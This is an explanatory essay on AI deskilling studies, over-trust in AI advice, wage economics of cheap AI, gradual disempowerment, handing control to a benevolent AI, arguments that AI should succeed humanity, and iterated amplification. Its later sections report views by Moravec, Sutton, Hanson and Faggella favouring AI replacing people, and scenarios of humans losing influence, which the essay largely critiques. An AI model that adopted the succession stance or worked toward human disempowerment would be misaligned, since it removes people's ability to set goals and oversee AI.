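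PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of the GPT Base students just asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may have come from students copying the chatbot's mistakes, which makes the result harder to apply to current models, since they seldom get school mathematics wrong. But a chatbot that was always right would give students even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

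AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The experiment did not detect a difference in benefit between these hints and hints written by human tutors. But a more capable model is not necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies at universities, found no reliable difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

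### Doctors on the days without AI

Adults might also lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

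Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The drop of six percentage points could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, and AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, although the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas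 found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
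|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear result was that the inexperienced doctors improved while using the software. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary. A doctor used to the software marking the screen may look less carefully on a day without it, then start looking carefully again once the software is permanently removed.

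Even a temporary loss matters if the software is often unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which it raised the detection rate by about 8.1 points. If that gain and the six-point loss were both accurate, and doctors used the software for half their patients, the overall rate would rise by only about one point:

0.5 × 8.1 − 0.5 × 6.0 = 1.05.

If they used the software for fewer than about 43% of patients, overall detection would be worse than before it arrived. A hospital that used it for everyone would gain the full 8.1 points but would also have the most trouble if the software failed.

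*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical research up to August 2026, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence of benefit is better for some narrow tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. It would be hard to justify withholding such help to preserve doctors' skills.

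### Answers that nobody checks

Failing to check a machine's work is more serious than losing a skill, because a person who has lost a skill can still notice when the machine gets something wrong. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's answers in place of their own reasoning. Their 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

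Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people with access to AI would still admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose these details because the model they used almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

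In the third experiment, which also measured confidence, participants without AI were right on 28% of the questions and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. With AI, they were right on 10%, but their confidence rose to about 76. Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. This raised accuracy among people with AI to 17%, still about half the 33% that paid participants achieved without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and people almost never declined to answer unless money was at stake.

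These experiments show how people treat bad advice, but they don't measure how often people get it. It is reasonable to believe an adviser who is usually right, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong. But they also felt far more certain than before, which would make them less likely to look for another source.

People can learn to be more careful if they find out when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. Some had a good assistant, which always argued for the correct answer, and others had a bad one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without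 that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. The participants' failure is easier to excuse for that reason, but the difficulty also makes their situation more like dealing with a superhuman AI, whose answers people couldn't easily check.

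Laziness is not always to blame, either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. The AI's best predictions improved their ratings by 53% to 67%, and its most misleading ones made them 96% to 120% worse. The predictions seemed to change how participants assessed the patients, even in cases they handled easily without the AI, and the researchers found no sign that participants had consciously left the decision to it.

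In all these experiments, someone had to check people's answers against the truth to discover the harm. A user who feels more confident and finishes faster may reasonably conclude that the assistant is helping.

### The Turing Trap

Losing a skill matters less to someone whose wages don't depend on it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that let people do new things. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

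Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. Machines would have herded the sheep, made the pottery and woven the tunics. People would have had plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from things that nobody in ancient Greece could make, so copying existing work leaves out most of what technology could do.

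When a machine makes workers more productive but can't run without them, they can demand a share of what it produces. They lose that bargaining power to whoever controls the machine if it replaces them. Without economic power, they then find it harder to get the political power to change the arrangement, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap.

He thinks several groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers have treated matching human ability as a natural goal. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business around what people and machines could do together. Governments often tax wages more heavily than profits. If two companies each make a billion dollars with AI, but one has a thousand employees and the other has none, the company with employees and its staff will generally pay more tax in total.

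This helps explain why companies might automate even when augmenting workers would create more value. But the distinction between automating and augmenting is less clear for a whole profession than for one worker. Software that lets one accountant do the work of ten augments that accountant, but it may put the other nine out of work unless people want much more accounting. The advice to augment also assumes that people still have something to add. If an AI does better alone than with a person, as it often did when it was the stronger partner, companies will automate even without excessive incentives to do so.

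### What an hour of human work would be worth

Some economists reply that people would still have jobs even if AI were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from operating. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, which means the secretary gives up less valuable work to do it than the surgeon would. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argued that if computing power is scarce, people will use it for whatever AI does best and leave other work to humans.

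Suppose an AI can either do $1,000 worth of research or translate four documents in an hour. A person can translate one document in that time but can't do the research. If the number of AIs is fixed, using one to translate four documents means giving up $1,000 of research, or $250 per document. An employer would then pay a person up to $250 an hour to translate. If AI became even better at research, human translators could earn more.

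But software is easy to copy. If running another copy of the AI costs $2 an hour, nobody has to take one away from research. The employer can start a new copy and get four documents for $2, or 50 cents each, so a person who translates one document an hour can earn at most 50 cents an hour. The general rule is:

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of AI ÷ hours of human work it does in that time.

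| Cost of an hour of AI | Hours of human work it does | Most an employer would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 | $250 |
| $200 | 4 | $50 |
| $2 | 4 | $0.50 |
| $2 | 0.1 | $20 |

Comparative advantage holds in every row, so people can always find work that somebody would gain from hiring them to do, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover rent and food. At 50 cents an hour, a 40-hour week brings in $20, and a minimum wage would end the job instead of raising the pay.

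Cheap AI would also lower many prices, so $20 might buy a lot of translation, medical advice and entertainment. It might not buy much land, energy or food, because AI companies would want the land and energy too.

If chips or electricity were so scarce that an hour of AI rented for $200, the same translator could earn up to $50. But if that hour cost only $2 to run, companies would have a strong incentive to build more capacity. High wages would last only while something that more investment couldn't fix, such as a shortage of materials or a legal limit, kept the supply down.

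Customers may also want a person to do the work. Chess fans still watch human players, although any good program would beat them, and many people would want a human priest or childminder. For those customers an AI is no substitute, so its low cost doesn't limit what the person can earn. This could support many well-paid jobs if enough people had money to spend. But if AI now did the work that most customers used to be paid for, demand would have to come from people with other income, such as shareholders or those receiving government payments.

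The last row of the table covers work that AI does badly, where a person could still earn a decent wage and might even do very well for a time. When machines do most of a process but not all of it, more output depends on the human part, which can make that part more valuable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be welcome, but we couldn't assume they would last.

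People could still avoid poverty, because an economy with very cheap AI would produce an enormous amount and governments could share it out. Whether governments would do so depends on why they serve people at all.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they treat people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no institution has ever been able to do without people, but AI could end it. The result would be gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their civilisation even though no AI has tried to take it.

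The economic argument starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour has received about 60% of the United States' national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make coffee and houses because people with wages want them. If AI does the work, money stops going mainly to workers, and companies gradually shift to producing for whoever or whatever has the money.

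Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to faster competitors that don't. Workers also have less reason to spend years learning to do something that a machine may soon do. The Turkish students gave up learning for a quick answer, and a sensible adult might make a similar choice about an entire career. As skilled people become scarcer, it becomes more necessary to use the machine, even before it is ready.

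Culture has also depended on people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing for followers as they pass from person to person. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but one that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to pass it on. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would disappear. AI could also test variations of an idea much faster than people, and find out what holds people's attention before they have learned to be wary of it.

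A pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another without any developer wanting it to, and this has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023 a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to take on the same character, though this did little harm.

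States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to give them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies might be in the same position.

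Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers know it. An AI that always obeys is more dangerous here than a person who sometimes doesn't. Developers could build an AI that refused such orders, but a government that expected to give them would probably buy a different AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having one institution correct another, as people often hope will happen, only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost work, citizens whose taxes used to fund the state would now depend on it, so it would have power over them just when it needed them less. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

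### How convincing is the argument?

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence but don't estimate how likely this is or how fast it would happen. Even labour's share of income, the clearest figure in their paper, stayed stable for a century. They accept that researchers still need to work out how to measure human influence and where any point of no return might lie.

Institutions may also depend less on people's usefulness than the argument requires. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet democratic governments compete for their votes. Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. That suggests strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among working relatives who expect to be old one day,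 so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

A further objection is that somebody would still own the AI. If every system obeys its owner, the owners keep their influence, and the danger is that a few people will have power over the rest. This is a fair criticism of the claim that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, but most people could still lose out. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would stay in charge. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who can't follow what their companies are doing might likewise lose control of them while still legally owning them.

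*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because mass unemployment and angry voters could interrupt that progress by cutting off investment or shutting down data centres. The more slowly people lost power, the more chances they would have to interrupt it.

Perhaps the most important objection is that good AI systems would warn people. If everyone had an honest superhuman adviser, it could point out that an arrangement was reducing their influence and help them organise. No earlier society that was slowly losing power had such advisers. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend developing AI "delegates" to represent people's interests.

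But knowing about a problem doesn't remove the incentives that cause it. Suppose there are ten companies, and each makes $5 million more if it replaces its staff with AI. Each time one does, each of the ten loses $1 million in sales, because the staff were also customers. A company that replaces its staff is therefore $4 million better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million, leaving it $5 million worse off.

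An honest adviser would explain this to each company but would still have to say that replacing its staff is profitable. It could also suggest that all ten companies agree not to replace their staff, help write the agreement, and check that nobody was cheating. Aligned AI could do the most good here, because agreements often fail when nobody can verify them. Such an agreement would work best when every party would be worse off without it. If the companies gained and only the workers lost, the companies' advisers would have no reason to propose an agreement, and the workers' advisers would have little to offer the companies. The workers would need to act through politics while they still had influence.

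People would also have to believe the right adviser. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who got no feedback couldn't tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong. Voters seldom get clear feedback on whether a policy worked, and any feedback may come years later.

### People with better AI and people with worse

An obedient AI serves the person instructing it, and people's interests can conflict. If two neighbours use AI to learn Spanish or treat an illness, the one with the slightly worse AI loses nothing to the other. But in a lawsuit, an auction or an election, the person with the better AI can win at the other's expense. The loser would find it hard to distinguish the winner's AI from a rival, even though both systems did exactly what they were told.

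For example, an insurer's AI might find a legitimate reason to reduce every claim by 5%, and customers with weaker assistants might not see how to challenge it. Each loss would be too small to fight over, but the insurer would save 5% of everything it would otherwise have paid out. Giving everybody an assistant would not solve this unless the assistants were about equally good.

Persuasion makes the inequality more serious because it can affect the rules themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations. A company that opposed a law could use the same ability to argue its case to every voter, patiently and knowledgeably. A successful conversation in an experiment doesn't show that AI can swing an election, since voters hear from many sources over months and may forget most of what they hear.

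The other side could use AI too, and voters might end up better informed after hearing both, provided that truth has some advantage. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that it does. Arguing for the truth made their AI more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their answer. In a contest between equally good persuaders, the side that could afford more conversations might therefore do better than the side that was right. People also trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human ones, so campaigners who could afford only human volunteers would be at a further disadvantage.

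### Rule by a benevolent AI

Some people would solve these problems by handing control to an AI that cares about everyone. In the essay *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard this as one of the better outcomes. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

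The essay discusses a version of this "handover" from the writer Scott Alexander. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. He asks why we shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". An AI that did so would be perfectly obedient, but people might never give it another order that mattered.

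Teslo objects that people would then be well cared for but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. It is unclear what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and finds no satisfying explanation of how people would remain useful to one another. The objection about losing control would stand even if the AI were as kind as its supporters hoped, because it concerns who decides as well as how well things turn out.

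People already give up a good deal of control in return for safety and comfort. Few passengers want to fly the plane, and most citizens take little part in government. But passengers still choose where to go, and citizens can vote a government out. Handing control to AI would be much more like losing the vote than trusting a pilot, because people would no longer have those powers.

The main worry in an article published by Forethought, a research organisation, is that AI could make the moral beliefs of people in the 21st century permanent. Earlier generations were badly wrong about slavery, for example, and we are probably wrong about something too. The article therefore argues that if people hand over control, they should choose AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ greatly from current practice.

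This is a good reason not to make today's beliefs permanent, but it is also a reason to be careful about handing control to AI, which could be a permanent decision made by the same fallible people. They could reduce that risk by keeping the right to take control back. But to use that right, their descendants would have to notice that something had gone wrong, probably with the AI's help, and still know how to run a society without it.

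## Would AI successors count as an extension of humanity?

An AI could extend humanity as a whole without extending any one person's mind. Some writers think AI already does this, because intelligence has always belonged to groups and AI is a new way of pooling it. Others think AI could continue humanity even if it replaced every living person.

### Superintelligence before computers

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His examples, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things no person can do alone. He sees AI as another way to map the relationships between people and so extend them. Two weeks later at Columbia, he urged listeners to accept that "we are the superintelligence",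 according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*.

One of Weyl's examples was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own step. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so someone had to bet on which information mattered most. Weyl thinks AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

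Corporations and religions have often treated people badly, including their own members. But they have always depended on people, who could refuse an order, go on strike or leave. A corporation staffed by AI might have nobody who could do that, so long experience with corporations staffed by people is a limited guide to it.

### Libraries, markets and language models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a market price. Someone buying bread doesn't need to know about the harvest, the miller's rent or the cost of diesel, because the price sums them up. The summary is "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover all the original detail from it. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of human writing, and it can also rearrange what it has summarised. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for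 a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

A summary can leave out details that matter a great deal to some people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where standard grades of grain let buyers trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into the poor to reach a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. The grades extended what the market as a whole could do, but the farmers felt cheated and had trouble explaining how.

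Farrell and colleagues contrasted these technologies with intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do all this one day, but they thought existing systems were very far from it and that making large models larger would not produce such an agent.

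### When the technology makes discoveries

This still seems right as an account of where a model's knowledge comes from. Claude and Cogentic learned from mathematics that people had written. Farrell and colleagues also expected large models to find patterns that no individual had noticed, so a discovery by a machine doesn't refute their view.

Their claim that models have no conception of truth and falsity now seems weaker, at least in mathematics. Before Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians had twice announced the opposite answer. A system that only reproduced the balance of opinion in its training data would have been unlikely to contradict them. One could object that only the proof checker can tell what is true, but people use the model and the checker together, and the combination can tell a good proof from a bad one.

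Agents that run a program, look at the result and change their plan also have the first three abilities to some degree. There is much less evidence that they have the fourth, because people still set most of the goals. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, describes a move towards agentic systems that generate their own hypotheses, but a hypothesis is usually an answer to a question that somebody else wanted answered.

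When Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in 2026, they called it a "category error" to treat large models as early versions of agents with their own motives. They focused on social effects and set aside scientific uses such as protein folding. That is reasonable for social scientists, but it leaves out some of the hardest tests of their claim. Something can also draw its knowledge from other people and still be an agent, as a historian does when learning about the past almost entirely from other people's writing.

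### A society made mostly of machines

James Evans, another of the four authors, has since defended a version of the collective view that includes AI agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it is godlike. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond their members' lifetimes. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

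They find the same pattern inside AI models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, but rewarding them only for correct answers made the debates more common. Experiments that encouraged the debates showed that they contributed to the models' accuracy.

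This is evidence that reasoning works well as a conversation, but not that people have to take part. If anything, a model that supplies its own critics needs human ones less. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents, under some conditions, accumulated a culture by building institutions, setting norms and reusing one another's work.

Evans and colleagues say that people will remain in the loop, but they also expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, fewer than one mind in a hundred would be human. A small minority can still be powerful, as the owners of large companies are. Evans and colleagues also want institutions in which people and AI systems check one another. But they don't explain why those institutions would keep needing people, as the scribe's system needed scribes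 even though they may not have understood it.

Every market and bureaucracy in history would have stopped if all the people had disappeared. A society of AI agents that could repair its own machines might continue, and it would then be a successor to humanity, no matter how social its intelligence was.

### Mind children and bootloaders

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of AI successors. Torres's hostile Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes his claim that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take over. Moravec called these machines "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans".

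The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are now giving AIs the tendencies that culture carries, such as humour, friendship, law and curiosity, and AIs will pass them on to the AIs they build. He concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

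This argument depends mainly on an unusual definition of genes. Under that definition, a teacher's pupils would also be the teacher's descendants, which is true in a sense, but few parents would see a pupil as a substitute for their child. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) criticises Hanson for failing to make a basic distinction. The instinct to protect one's children evolved because they carry their parents' DNA, and an AI carries none. Even if natural selection favours something, that doesn't mean people ought to want it.

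Hanson also imagines someone who would ban people from leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He thinks this is absurd because no space people exist yet, so nobody has a side to defend. He grants that once both groups exist, it might make sense for people to support their own. This concession matters more now than in 2023, since people already live alongside AI agents.

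According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk tweeted in August 2014 that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for AI, the image Altman used three years later. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That doesn't strictly follow, since AI could go to the stars while people stayed alive on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also notes that Musk still warns about AI's risks.

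Moravec's image of AI as humanity's children implies that AI would inherit some of our character, since children take after their parents. Musk's image of humanity as a bootloader implies no such inheritance. A bootloader hands control to the operating system but passes on none of its own character, so the operating system would not be considered an extension of it.

### Is replacement likely?

Sutton calls succession to AI "inevitable" and says people should not resist it. But inevitability wouldn't make succession good, and people could still have reason to resist it, just as they see doctors even though everyone dies.

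In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) explains why he gave up the view in his title. He still expects machines to surpass people at practically everything that matters, but he thinks people want to go on existing too badly to accept being replaced. He argues that investors would not pay for a replacement for humanity, and that people might use AI to perfect the human body instead of leaving it behind.

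Gradual disempowerment would not require anyone to fund replacement as a project, which weakens the point about investors. Shapiro considers such a process and is not convinced, partly because he thinks many people would choose to stay human. But they could stay human and still have no influence. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an expert essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, is much gloomier. It predicts that AI will surpass people in all areas in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and that complete disempowerment and extinction could follow.

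In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) argues that enthusiasts have not thought about how the change would happen. Torres writes that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings, and suggests that an attempt could end in conflict. Torres cites no survey for this figure, but it would be surprising if most people were in favour.

The unpopularity of replacing humans with AI may not do much to prevent it, though. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, says that few people think AI should supplant humans, but those few "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

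### Would successors share human values?

Hanson is right that AI picks up a lot from people. Today's models learn from human writing and can discuss love or justice at length, but they could do that without caring about either. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic also reported that attempts to train values into models often generalise poorly.

Values could also fade later. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's values. After 100 generations, about 37% would be left. That would take 2,500 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but only 50 years for AIs that replaced themselves every six months.

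Hanson reasonably replies that human values change too. Our ancestors would dislike much of what we believe, and few of us wish they had been able to prevent the change. He describes AI that stays aligned forever as enslaved or mind-controlled, and wants artificial descendants to choose what they become. In an interview for The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made its civilisations robust.

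Human descendants, however, will still be born helpless, grow up among other people and know that they will die. These conditions probably limit how strange their values can become, and an AI need not share any of them. A separate argument, in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, is that people should spend more than ten of the next billion years thinking about where values ought to go before letting them drift irreversibly. Even if people waited a million years, nearly all of the billion would remain.

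The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a more basic doubt in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She argues that AI is "dark inside", with no consciousness and no feelings of pain, joy, fear or love. She objects to the word "superhuman" because it treats people as slow problem-solvers and so devalues everything else about them. The discoveries of 2026 don't answer her, since she was writing about experience, not ability. If she is right, a galaxy full of AI could describe friendship perfectly without anyone there experiencing it.

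Sutton, by contrast, says that our consciousness can go on without humans. Neither he nor Vallor can point to an agreed test for consciousness in machines. Whether machines are conscious matters because a person who would gladly leave the future to happy silicon minds might be horrified to leave it to machines that felt nothing.

### Would it make up for the loss of people?

Some people think AI successors would count as an extension of humanity if they were conscious, shared our values and lived wonderful lives. Everyone alive today will be dead within about 120 years, and others will take their place. If those successors were happier, wiser and far more numerous, it could seem like prejudice to insist that they be biological.

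A milder argument appeals even to people who want humanity to survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, finds several who stress that human bodies are fragile and badly suited to travel between stars. On this view, AI would be insurance for humanity rather than its replacement, because it could carry life that began on Earth, or at least a record of it, beyond the reach of a disaster here.

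The usual objection is that benefiting one person does not make up for killing another. For example, it would be wrong to murder a family because a happier family wanted their house. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people with views like Sutton's are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

But AI might replace humanity without anyone being killed, because people could stop having children. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which everybody has become infertile, and Agnes Callard puts the case to Hanson in Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*. Nobody in that world dies early, yet the thought of it disturbs most people. Whether AI successors would console them probably depends on what they hoped would continue. A mathematician might be glad that AIs would go on proving theorems, but someone who wanted grandchildren,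 or wanted their language and town to survive, would still have lost what they hoped for.

The writer Daniel Faggella goes further and argues that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro replies that being superior doesn't entitle anybody to take over, which seems right. He also says that Faggella's view requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and beyond redemption. That claim is less fair, because a person could admire humanity and still think that something better might follow it, as parents often hope their children will be better than they are.

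### Heirs that nobody chose

If AI successors would displace people, those people would have a strong claim to be asked first, and so far hardly any of them have been. A defender of mind children might argue that AI developers don't need permission, just as parents don't ask their neighbours for permission to have a child, but a child doesn't normally displace the neighbours. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats succession as one way for humanity to give up setting its own goals, and warns that an ideology in favour of doing so could gain support.

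AI successors that replaced everyone would fail every test of an extension, because no people would be left to set goals, judge results or switch anything off. Human grandchildren also fail these tests once their grandparents are dead, yet we still say that a family continues through them. Critics of the successor view argue that AI would need more than a causal link to humanity, such as having learned from human writing, to count as its continuation in this sense. They say people would have to have agreed to be succeeded, and the AI would have to keep enough of what they cared about. Merging with AI would be another way for humanity to continue, if the merged person were still the same person.

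Some supporters would answer that neither condition matters, because a good future is good whoever lives in it. That position is coherent, but it makes the talk of children and descendants unnecessary. On this view, the value of successors doesn't depend on extending humanity, and they would be just as valuable if they came from another planet.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if AI spread to other stars and left people alive and free on Earth. People would then have heirs without dying out, although they would still need the AI to leave the Sun for their use.

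## Can AI be kept an extension of people by design or by law?

People can try to prevent superhuman AI from becoming a rival or leaving them without influence. Some researchers have proposed ways of training AI that keep human judgement central to what it does. Others would limit what companies may build, or change the order in which they build it. Competition is a problem for all these proposals, because a company or country that accepts a restriction may fall behind one that doesn't.

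### Superhuman answers from human judgement

Developers often train a model by having people score its answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for anyone to score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, suggested a way round this called iterated amplification:

1. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model. The person gives each copy a smaller question and combines the replies.
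2. Developers train a new model to give the same answers as the assisted person, but faster and without the person.
3. The person gets copies of the new model, uses them to answer harder questions, and the developers train again.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, summarises the cycle in a formula:

next model = Distil(Amplify(person, current model)).

Distilling here means training a fast model to imitate a slow process. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its network predicts good moves, and its search uses those predictions to look ahead and find better ones. Training adjusts the network to predict what the search would choose, which improves the next search. Go's rules determine who won, but Christiano and colleagues use no outside score, so the quality of the answers depends on how well the person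 divides the questions and combines the replies.

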